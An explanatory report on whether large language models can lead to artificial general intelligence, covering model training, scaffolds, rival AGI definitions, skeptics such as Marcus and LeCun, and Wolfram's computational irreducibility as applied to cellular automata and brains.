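# Are large language models a path to artificial general intelligence? The skeptical case and the argument from computational irreducibility

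## What is being argued, and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the AI industry expects them, or something built on them, to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system that can do and learn the range of intellectual tasks a capable person can. A number of researchers disagree, including some who helped found modern AI. Most of them say the networks have the wrong design or learn in the wrong way. Some add that a human mind is a process nobody can shorten, so a model trained on people's writing cannot replace the thinking that produced it.

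The argument intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed it met the bar for AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still falls below the conventional definitions, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Both men had access to the same published test results. Their disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about what "LLM" and "AGI" mean.

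### How a language model is built and run

An LLM is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of existing text and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's artificial neurons. The adjustments reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. With logarithms to base 2, −log p is 1 bit if the network gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it a probability of one hundredth. The network learns whatever grammar or geography helps lower this average, without anyone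 programming it in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Most leading models are transformers, networks with an "attention" mechanism that picks out the parts of the text most relevant to the current token. The text goes through a fixed number of layers in a single pass, which produces one token. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

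Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. For years the reward came mainly from human preferences, but the method that matters most for this debate uses tasks that a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program tests each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A successful attempt need not resemble anything a person has written. "Imitator of human text" is therefore a fair description of a model that has only been pre-trained, but a less accurate one of the models on sale in 2026.

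The same training teaches models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text that the network reads on its next pass, so a hard question can get far more computation than an easy one even though every pass is the same size. The safety report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and made-up reasons. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that two of them fitted badly, and answered "coffee beans". According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this sort of later training and from computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

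Engineers call the ordinary software around a model a scaffold or harness. The Infobae column *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The scaffold is the program on the other side that reads each slip, carries out the errand and decides what information goes back in. Model and scaffold together make an agent, which can search the web, run code, look at the result and try again for hours. The weights set in training do not change while it works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* puts this near the centre of the skeptics' complaint, since people keep learning from experience. Developers partly compensate by retraining the model periodically and giving it stores of recent facts to consult.

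### Two meanings of "LLM"

Every serious product of 2026 is a model plus a scaffold, so someone who says "LLMs" cannot do something may mean the network alone or the whole assembly. Marcus means the network. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code for Claude Code, its programming agent. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines and did not include the model itself. Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* points to a 3,167-line file at its centre with 486 branch points, much of it nested if-then rules of the kind AI researchers wrote by hand decades ago, and concludes that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". He calls it neurosymbolic, a hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules, and sees its success as vindication.

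Marcus is right about the label, but his explanation of Claude Code's success is weaker. According to Infobae, researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program performs it. But a line count is weak evidence of which part does the intellectual work. The hand-written rules in 1980s expert systems contained the specialist's knowledge, whereas in an agent the model supplies that knowledge and the scaffold only handles permissions, tools and memory. Showing that the rules rather than the model made Claude Code good would require varying them separately, and Marcus's post includes no such comparison.

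One comparison that did hold the model fixed comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep that reasoning. So the scaffold matters a great deal, but by this account it gave the model only its own earlier reasoning, which is quite different from adding a symbolic planner.

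Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, makes a broader claim than Marcus. He says that systems *built on* LLMs, including agents, lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot predict the consequences of their actions. An agent doing a long job well therefore counts against LeCun's claim but not against Marcus's. For clarity, this report uses "LLM" for the network, including one trained with reinforcement learning, and "system" or "agent" for the network together with its scaffold.

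### What would count as general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-wrote, sorts the rival definitions of AGI by two criteria. The first is whether the system must already do the tasks or be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: everything, everything important, or only what humans can do.

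OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which judges a system by how well it does the work people are paid to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests them separately. François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. On his view, a program that plays good chess after fifty games is more intelligent than one that plays equally well after fifty million.

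The same system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, against 27% for GPT-4. A zero for memory does not disqualify a system under the standard that the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego proposed in *Nature* in February 2026. Their first level is fluent conversation, and their second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They do not require the third, superhuman level. Frontier LLMs already meet the first two, according to a summary by Erika Johnson of the same university. In reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI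 had always meant flexible competence in novel situations, and that high scores on known tests are weak evidence of it.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AGI has arrived against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological profile or skill acquisition, and he could not settle it under the economic definition without data on machines replacing workers. Because he chose and scored everything himself, the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement.

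The skill-learning standard also gives skeptics less support than it did in 2025. Systems then were weak at learning new skills, but Astra, with its adapter, has come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in the spirit of Chollet's definition. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which asks a model to automate whole workflows and is therefore closer to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The organisation behind the ARC tests warns that success on its closed, rule-bound puzzles does not prove AGI. Only days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

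### Three conclusions and who draws them

People often conflate three claims: that no computer can have general intelligence, that LLMs alone will not reach it, and that it will not come soon. The first implies the other two, but almost no other inference between them is valid. LLMs alone might fail while an LLM in a good scaffold, or a different kind of network, succeeds within a few years. Or LLMs might reach general intelligence by themselves but take decades. An argument about architecture therefore supports a prediction about timing only when combined with a premise about how long the missing piece will take to find.

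In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith draw the strongest conclusion, that AGI is impossible on any computer. Their standard for AGI is also high. The machine must be able to take a person's place in complex tasks in natural surroundings, where they think inexact predictions are not good enough.

LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, but he thinks this is some way off and that LLMs will not be enough. He proposes world models instead, which are networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. He has rejected LLMs more firmly at some times than at others. In February 2026 he called them a dead end, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. By June, in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*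 (2026), he described better language models as one possible path, though "kind of a slow way", and said his own alternative was "not going to happen next year" either. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots.

Marcus draws the same two conclusions for different reasons. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he denies that LLMs are a direct route to AGI but leaves room for other kinds of deep learning that work better with symbols. He has also told an audience at the Royal Society that society is betting about a trillion dollars on the premise that AGI is close, which he rejects.

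Chollet's definition supports the claim that LLMs will fall short of general intelligence to the extent that their skill depends on having seen similar tasks before. It does not rule out general intelligence in a machine or give a date for it.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued in 2024 that no feasible amount of data and computation would let a system of this type learn human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, disputes that their proof establishes this. He sorts the skeptics by the obstacle they allege. A task might be uncomputable, computable only in an impractical amount of time (intractable), beyond what the network can represent, or representable but unlearnable from the available data. A few critics deny that human language is a computational process at all. Guerzhoy places van Rooij and LeCun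 among those who argue that the task is unlearnable, and finds that a surprising number of other arguments also belong there once he states them exactly. He reads Marcus as saying either that the networks cannot represent symbolic reasoning or that it is intractable for them. If this sorting is right, much of the skeptical case concerns what a network can learn from the data it is given, which experiments can test, and comparatively little concerns the limits of computers in general.

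On the other side, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replies to LeCun that brains, like computers, are general in that they can in principle learn anything computable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models were general from the start. Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". Chen and his colleagues say that current LLMs qualify as AGI. In an interview that R&D World reported before Astra came out, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected the rest within a couple of years.

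### Why computational irreducibility came into it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced computational irreducibility in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process itself. Eclipses are reducible, since astronomers can predict the date of one a century ahead without simulating every second in between. Wolfram's examples of irreducible processes include rows of black and white cells that change by a simple fixed rule, where he found no way to get the millionth row except by computing the rows before it. The idea came into the debate about AI because an LLM looks like a shortcut. It is a compressed model of what human minds have put into writing, and it spends a fixed amount of computation on each pass. If the thinking behind a good paragraph is irreducible, the argument goes, a model can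 reproduce the look of such paragraphs but cannot arrive at new ones without doing the thinking. This assumes that minds are irreducible and that a machine must follow the same steps as a particular mind to match its abilities, though two chess players can be equally strong and rarely choose the same move.

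## Computational irreducibility and what has been proved about it

The rows of black and white cells in Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, in which all the cells change together, step by step, under one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary automata, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its colour in the next row depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours in the current row. Three cells can have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 colour combinations, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

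| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right is black. Under rule 30, a cell copies the one above-left if the cells directly above and above-right are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour. The two rules are about equally simple to write down, but only rule 90 has a known shortcut.

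### A formula for rule 90 and none for rule 30

Suppose rule 90 starts from a single black cell in row 0. Counting black as 1 and white as 0, each later cell is the sum of the two cells diagonally above it, with 1 + 1 = 0. A cell is therefore black if an odd number of zigzag paths lead down to it from the first black cell, and white otherwise. A path to row t that steps right k times ends 2k places in from the left edge of the pattern. The number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t. No path reaches a cell an odd number of places in, so those cells are always white.

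A nineteenth-century theorem lets us check whether C(t, k) is odd without computing it. C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000. For the cell 128 places in from the left edge of row one million, k is 64, or 2⁶. One million has a 1 in the 2⁶ position, so the cell is black. For the cell two places in, k is 1, and the last binary digit of one million is 0, so the cell is white. Each check takes a few operations on two binary numbers of at most twenty digits. Running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates, since row i has 2i + 1 cells and the total up to row n is roughly n².

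For rule 30 from the same start, the only known general approach is to run it or do a similar amount of work, although parts of the pattern are regular. As Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* describes, the diagonals next to the left edge settle into stripes, and those along the right edge repeat in cycles whose lengths are powers of 2. But the cycles quickly get longer towards the middle. The 54th diagonal from the right repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, and the centre cell of row t lies t diagonals in from the right edge. The centre column looks like a series of coin tosses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) counted 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white cells in its first billion, a gap that a fair coin could easily produce.

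Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about this column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps of computation. The third question is about irreducibility, but running the rule takes about n² updates, so a proof that n steps are necessary would still leave room for a much faster method. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an amateur project working on the first question, still listed all three as open in October 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a solution since. The fact that a problem remains open is weaker evidence that it is hard than it used to be. In November 2026, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis,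 which had been open for 167 years.

### Wolfram's conjecture and his later principle

According to Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, physics owes much of its success to formulas that skip steps, such as those used to predict eclipses. In 1985 Wolfram conjectured that most physical systems that one can simulate step by step have no shortcut to the nth step. He expected most automata with random-looking or intricate behaviour to be irreducible.

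His evidence came from computer experiments, in which a reducible rule can look irreducible. From a random first row, rule 90 also produces rows that look random. Yet after 1,024 steps each cell is the sum, again with 1 + 1 = 0, of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the first row. Similar formulas hold whenever the number of steps is a power of 2.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram went further and proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple carry out computations of equal sophistication. If so, scientists' brains and computers have no general advantage over the systems they study, and scientists should not expect to predict a system's behaviour faster than the system produces it. The Principle is a hypothesis, and "obviously simple" has no exact definition.

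The best support for it comes from proofs of universality. A system is universal if, given a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Matthew Cook proved this of rule 110, another elementary automaton. In 2007 Alex Smith proved it of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. His machine has only two internal states and three symbols. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents the proof as new evidence for the Principle. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) reproduced rule 110 by alternating three trivial rules along the row, and over 90% of random starts fell into that behaviour.

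So very simple systems can be capable of universal computation, as Wolfram predicted. But universality means that a system can carry out any computation if its initial state is chosen suitably. It doesn't establish what the system computes from an ordinary initial state, or whether a faster method could get the same result.

### Making the definition exact

Informally, a process is irreducible if the only way to reach its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a program could keep a slightly altered copy of every row of an automaton and correct it only at the end. The program would never write down the automaton's actual earlier rows, but this is hardly a shortcut. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) looked for a definition that would handle such cases, and rejected four before settling on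 a fifth.

They began with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Defining an automaton as irreducible if its nth row always takes a longer program to output than the number n does would wrongly include an automaton that adds a black cell to each end of the row at every step, since anyone can write down its nth row without computing the earlier ones.

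They then tried Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is the time the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. Requiring every row to be deeper than the last is too rigid, because an irreducible automaton might occasionally produce a shallow row. Requiring a depth of order n² in the long run avoids that problem but has two others. A yes-or-no quantity, such as the colour of the centre cell, is always 0 or 1, and neither is deep, even if it is hard to find out which comes next. The shortest program may also differ from row to row, whereas a shortcut has to be a single program that works for every n.

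The fourth attempt was about speed alone: no program that computes every row takes fewer than about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye thought this captured half of the idea. It left out the other half, that the program has to follow roughly the same path as the automaton. Their final definition adds it in four steps:

1. A simulator is one program that, for any n, writes out rows 1, 2, 3 and so on in order until it reaches row n.
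2. An efficient simulator is one that no other simulator beats by more than a constant factor. Call its running time T(n).
3. An approximation is a program that, on its way to row n, writes a series of records, one for each earlier row. A fixed translator program must be able to turn the ith record into row i in F(i) steps, where F(n) grows more slowly than T(n)/n, the average cost of one row.
4. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes its nth row for all n is an approximation.

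From this they proved that an irreducible automaton has no faster method. By the definition, any program that computes every row leaves a trail of records. Running the translator on each record as it appears turns the program into a simulator, and the translations add a negligible amount to T(n). Since no simulator beats T(n) by more than a constant factor, the original program doesn't either.

Constant-factor speedups do not count here, because a Turing machine with a larger set of symbols can do the work of several steps in one. A computer could therefore run an irreducible process a thousand times faster than nature does without contradicting the theorem. The definition also applies only to an infinite sequence of states, because, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program for any single answer just prints it.

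They did not prove that any particular system meets their definition. Their candidates included rules 30 and 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the factorials n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. The last two now look doubtful. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, points out that a program can square 3ⁿ to get 3²ⁿ, skipping most of the powers in between, and the same works for powers of 2. A program can also multiply the factors of n! in any order, so it need not compute the smaller factorials. Zwirn refined the definition and put more emphasis on whether a program must compute every earlier value, since a function could be slow to compute without requiring this.

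### Hard functions exist, but which systems compute them?

Computer scientists have proved that some computations cannot be made much faster. The main result is the time hierarchy theorem. If f(n) is greater than n and g(n) grows faster than log n, a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems with inputs of length n in about f(n) × g(n) steps but not in f(n). For instance, it can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in n².

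The proof constructs such a problem using a program D that takes the text of another program M as its input. D runs M on M's own text for f(n) steps and, if M gives an answer, outputs the opposite. Any program that always finishes within f(n) steps therefore gives a different answer from D when run on its own text. So no program that fast can compute what D computes. D needs only slightly longer than f(n) steps, because simulating another program step by step multiplies the running time by about log n.

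The theorem guarantees that hard functions exist, and its proof gives an example, constructed to differ from every fast program in its output. But the theorem provides no test for whether rule 30, a storm or a cell is hard in the same way.

The argument extends to universal machines, because greatly speeding one up on all its inputs would speed up every program it can run, which the theorem rules out. For this reason the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call rule 110 the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible. They consider every possible first row, including rows that encode difficult programs. Zwirn and Delahaye later list the rule as unproven because they consider only what grows from a single black cell. Universality doesn't settle that case, since a universal machine can be easy to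 predict on a particular input, as a laptop is when given an empty program.

Another way to get proofs is to check every program of a given size. Wolfram did this in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) for the 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols. About 1.45 million of them always halt, and they compute about 18,000 different functions. For about 13,000 of these functions, only one machine computes the function, apart from a trivially equivalent one, so no machine of that size can compute it faster.

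That is a real lower bound, but it sometimes depends on limiting the size of the machine. Machine 1342057 takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits in its input, and no machine with three states has a shortcut. But the machine only adds a small number to its input, and the number to add repeats in a cycle of 16. A somewhat larger program could look at the last four binary digits, add the right number and finish almost immediately.

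### How irreducibility differs from chaos, undecidability and NP-hardness

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they make prediction fail. The difficulty is measuring the start precisely enough, whereas irreducibility can occur even when the start is known exactly, as it is for rule 30. A chaotic system can also have a shortcut. The logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by 4x(1 − x) at every step, is a standard example of chaos. Yet if x₀ = sin²θ, then the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so anyone who knows θ to enough digits can go straight to step n. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of candidates for irreducibility includes a version of this map with a limited number of digits, where the formula fails because the value is rounded at every step.

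A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The classic example is whether a given program will ever halt. Finding the nth row of an automaton is always decidable, because one can run the rule n times. Questions with no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever die out, can be undecidable. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably because they had no better definition of irreducibility. That blurs the difference between a question that takes a lot of computation to answer and one that no algorithm can answer in every case.

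Work from October 2026 shows that a computation can have shortcuts even when it is unknown whether it ever halts. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a Gemini-based system that studied 11 six-state Turing machines. For each machine, the system found rules that cover many steps at once and proved them in the proof-checking language Lean. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

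NP-hardness concerns how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists expect, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. In November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI posted AI-generated proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but Not Boring reported only rumours of a solution to the original question.

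An irreducible process may take little computation compared with an NP-hard problem. The first n rows of rule 30 take about n² updates, and a laptop can produce thousands of rows in a moment. If the rule is irreducible, no shortcut can substantially reduce that work, but it is still feasible. NP-hardness is a more serious obstacle for anyone who needs exact answers to every large case, because the work soon becomes infeasible.

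### Predicting the coarse picture

All of this concerns exact prediction, but people seldom need every detail. An engineer needs the pressure of a gas, not the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether automata that look irreducible become predictable when one ignores the details of individual cells.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked at it only every N steps. They then gave each possible block a label, using fewer labels than there are blocks, so some information was lost. For N = 3 there are eight possible blocks, and one might label the all-black block 1 and the other seven 0. The labelling works if the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's label N steps later, whatever details the labels leave out. The labels then form a coarser cellular automaton of their own. Running the original and labelling the result gives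 exactly the same row as labelling the start and running the coarser automaton.

They tried different block sizes and labellings on all 256 elementary rules, and for 240 of them found at least one combination that worked. Sometimes the coarse rule was much simpler than the original. Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns, but with the labelling just described it turns into rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it were black. Black regions shrink from both ends at a steady rate until they disappear.

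Such a prediction can be accurate but contain little information. Rule 128 correctly predicts what happens to large black regions under rule 146. From a random start, though, those regions soon vanish. After that, the coarse description shows only that no block is entirely black, and it omits the complicated pattern that continues in the individual cells.

The result for rule 110 is weaker still. With blocks of five cells, rule 110 reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the first row. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled it 1 and every other block 0. The coarse automaton then correctly predicts that 01010 will never appear after the first row, which they acknowledge is trivial. Their other coarse versions of rule 110 kept more information but simplified the rule only slightly. With blocks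 of 11 cells, they could drop only 463 of the 2,048 possible labels. Their work therefore proves that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but they did not find an informative one in rule 110, the only elementary rule they counted as proven irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found no labelling for 16 rules. Twelve of these, rules 30, 45 and 106 and their mirror images and colour reversals, look random. The other four, rule 154 and its counterparts, settle into simple repeating or nested patterns. Failure to coarse-grain a rule is therefore poor evidence that it is irreducible. They did not know whether a more powerful computer would have succeeded, and in the longer paper they argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

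Their method also covers only one kind of approximate question, since it requires labels that evolve without error. Statistical predictions can allow some errors. For example, about half of the first billion centre cells of rule 30 are black, so one can predict the same for the next million, though nobody has proved that the pattern holds forever.

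## The argument that minds are computationally irreducible

How much detail one can leave out matters even more for brains than for cellular automata. If intelligence depends on exactly what each neuron does, and no method can shorten that activity, then a network that has only learned to predict people's writing may lack whatever produced the writing. In full, the argument has six steps:

1. The activity of a human brain is computationally irreducible.
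2. General intelligence depends on the fine detail of that activity, so a system that followed only a coarser description of it would not be generally intelligent.
3. An LLM is a shortcut. Developers train it on the outputs of human brains, and it does not carry out the activity that produced them.
4. An LLM therefore cannot reproduce general intelligence.
5. The remaining routes are to simulate a brain or to rerun the evolution that produced brains, and both are far off.
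6. AGI is therefore far off.

This version is a reconstruction. Several authors assert parts of it, but none discussed here asserts all six steps. Wolfram, who supplied the central idea, rejects the second step.

Bitonti's blog post *What Large Language Models Aren’t—Yet* comes closest to making the whole argument, but it applies irreducibility to the world that a network would have to explore and does not claim that brains are irreducible. Bitonti argues that neural networks compress past data, whereas an irreducible process, such as evolution, has no shortcut and must run before anyone can know where it leads. Bitonti concludes that networks can recombine what people have already written but cannot discover anything.

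Wolfram claims in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that most of the activity of neurons is "mired in computational irreducibility". Zwirn and Delahaye only ask readers to assume that the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible and to consider what would follow.

Others also argue, from biology, that intelligence depends on the brain's own workings. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, ties general intelligence to how living things are organised, and predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make a similar claim about consciousness, which they think depends on the physical dynamics of metabolism.

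### Are brains irreducible?

Nobody has proved that brains are computationally irreducible. Nobody has proved even rule 30 irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, and a brain fits their definition much less well. The definition applies to an endless sequence of states that follow from an exact rule, whereas a brain lasts for a limited time, has noisy cells and keeps receiving new input. To prove a brain irreducible, a researcher would first have to decide what its states are, which inputs to include and how exact a prediction has to be.

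Without a proof, the evidence is mostly failed attempts to find a shortcut. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that Wolfram does not seem to take a position on whether an irreducible process has no shortcut or merely no known one, and argues that his principle allows the weaker reading. Some of his own evidence supports only that reading. For his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a simple neural network on many solutions of the three-body problem, which asks how three masses move under one another's gravity. The network did fairly well on simple trajectories and badly on complicated ones, and he counts the failure as further evidence that the problem is irreducible. But one simple network's failure is weak evidence that every other method would fail.

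A skeptic can still reasonably argue that the brain is computationally irreducible, since it contains about 100 billion neurons with perhaps 100 trillion connections, and much simpler systems appear to have no shortcut. Some human thinking is even provably irreducible in one sense. A person with enough paper and patience can follow any computer program by hand. The time hierarchy theorem implies, as it does for universal machines, that no method can predict all of this person's answers much faster than running the programs. However, ordinary computers already do this kind of thinking far better than people.

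Even if all brain activity is irreducible, a computer could still simulate it step by step. Wolfram himself argued in 1985 that a universal computer can simulate any physical system that contains a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate. Irreducibility therefore does not rule out AGI. Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, need a separate argument that no computer can model a mind well enough.

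The skeptic may answer that a simulation possible in principle could still take more computers than anyone will own this century. That may be true, but the difficulty would then come from the size of the brain and the amount of detail required. Irreducibility implies only that nobody can predict a brain exactly with much less computation than the brain itself performs, and the brain runs on about 20 watts.

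### How much of the detail does thinking need?

Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, and neurons die throughout adult life, yet people go on thinking. Wolfram adds that other parts of the brain can usually learn to take over a lost function. That is too optimistic about severe strokes but true of much smaller losses that nobody notices.

In Rule 30, by contrast, changing a single cell makes a difference that spreads down the pattern and scrambles a wider and wider region. If a train of thought depended on the state of every neuron in that way, the death of one neuron would soon turn it into a different thought. Because the thought normally survives, it must depend on some feature that many different detailed states share. Wolfram compares such features to attractors, stable patterns that a network settles into from many starting points. He also points out that the detailed activity differs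 from brain to brain, yet people can give one another comparable thoughts by talking.

This is good evidence that a coarser description would be enough, but it does not show that the coarser description is easy to compute. A laptop tolerates small errors in voltage because its circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. An engineer can therefore ignore the voltages and describe the machine by its bits, yet there may be no shortcut to finding out what its program will do. Human thoughts could be similar, unaffected by the death of a neuron but impossible to predict without going through the thinking itself. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results give the skeptic some support, since the coarse versions of rule 110 that kept much information were hardly simpler than the original.

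One can defend irreducibility with the laptop comparison, but only by giving up the claim about neurons. If the irreducible part of thinking happens among concepts and inferences, a machine that carries out those inferences has done the necessary computation, whatever its hardware. Zwirn also mentions earlier research in which irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents a problem. A brain might therefore be irreducible when described neuron by neuron and less so when described in terms of concepts.

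Jaeger insists on biology because organisms build and repair themselves. This gives them their first goal, staying alive, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from people. He lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence and holds that only three (reasoning, problem solving and some forms of learning) can be properly described in formal terms. The other four are using common sense, coping with ambiguity, setting one's own goals and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He concludes that algorithms cannot deal with these four because algorithms are formal.

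That inference is doubtful. Nobody has a precise theory of what makes a picture show a cat rather than a dog, as Wolfram notes, but neural networks learned to tell them apart. Setting goals is a stronger example, because a machine that only pursues other people's aims lacks something a bacterium has. But most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do or learn to do, and Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks. His argument is better suited to deciding whether a machine is an agent in the biological sense.

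Bishop and Nasuto repeat the philosopher John Searle's point that simulating something is different from producing it. For example, a weather model that correctly forecasts a storm produces no rain. They may be right that the same is true of consciousness, though they leave open whether an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious. But the point doesn't apply to intellectual abilities, because a valid proof written by a simulated mathematician would still be a proof.

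### Wolfram on brains and language models

Wolfram thinks brains have to work as they do because of irreducibility. Nobody could decide where to step next by simulating their surroundings in full. But he holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, regularities that let someone predict some aspect of the system without running all of it. Brains take in signals from a few million sensors, find regularities that matter to the animal, and reduce them to a few decisions a second. He thinks concepts and words are names for such regularities.

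Wolfram's claim that there are infinitely many pockets is weaker than it sounds, because many of them may be useless. One such pocket is that rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010 after the first row. Brains need regularities that are informative about food, objects and other people, and his general theory does not guarantee that these exist. The survival of animals is better evidence that they do.

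He also thinks that the core capabilities of brains and artificial networks depend little on the details of how they are built. He lists four things that do matter: having many inputs and few outputs, containing irreducible computation, learning from the world as it is, and being large enough. So Wolfram considers irreducible computation an ingredient of intelligence, but not one unique to brains. Natural20's *stephen wolfram told me the universe’s source code* describes an interview in which he said that evolution and the training of neural networks both find "lumps of irreducibility" and fit them together into something useful. If that is right, an LLM is not purely a shortcut, because although its training compresses human text, the resulting network performs a great deal of computation that may itself have no shortcut.

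To count as shortcuts in the strict sense, LLMs would have to use much less computation than a brain. Whether they do is also uncertain, because estimates of the brain's computation differ so widely.

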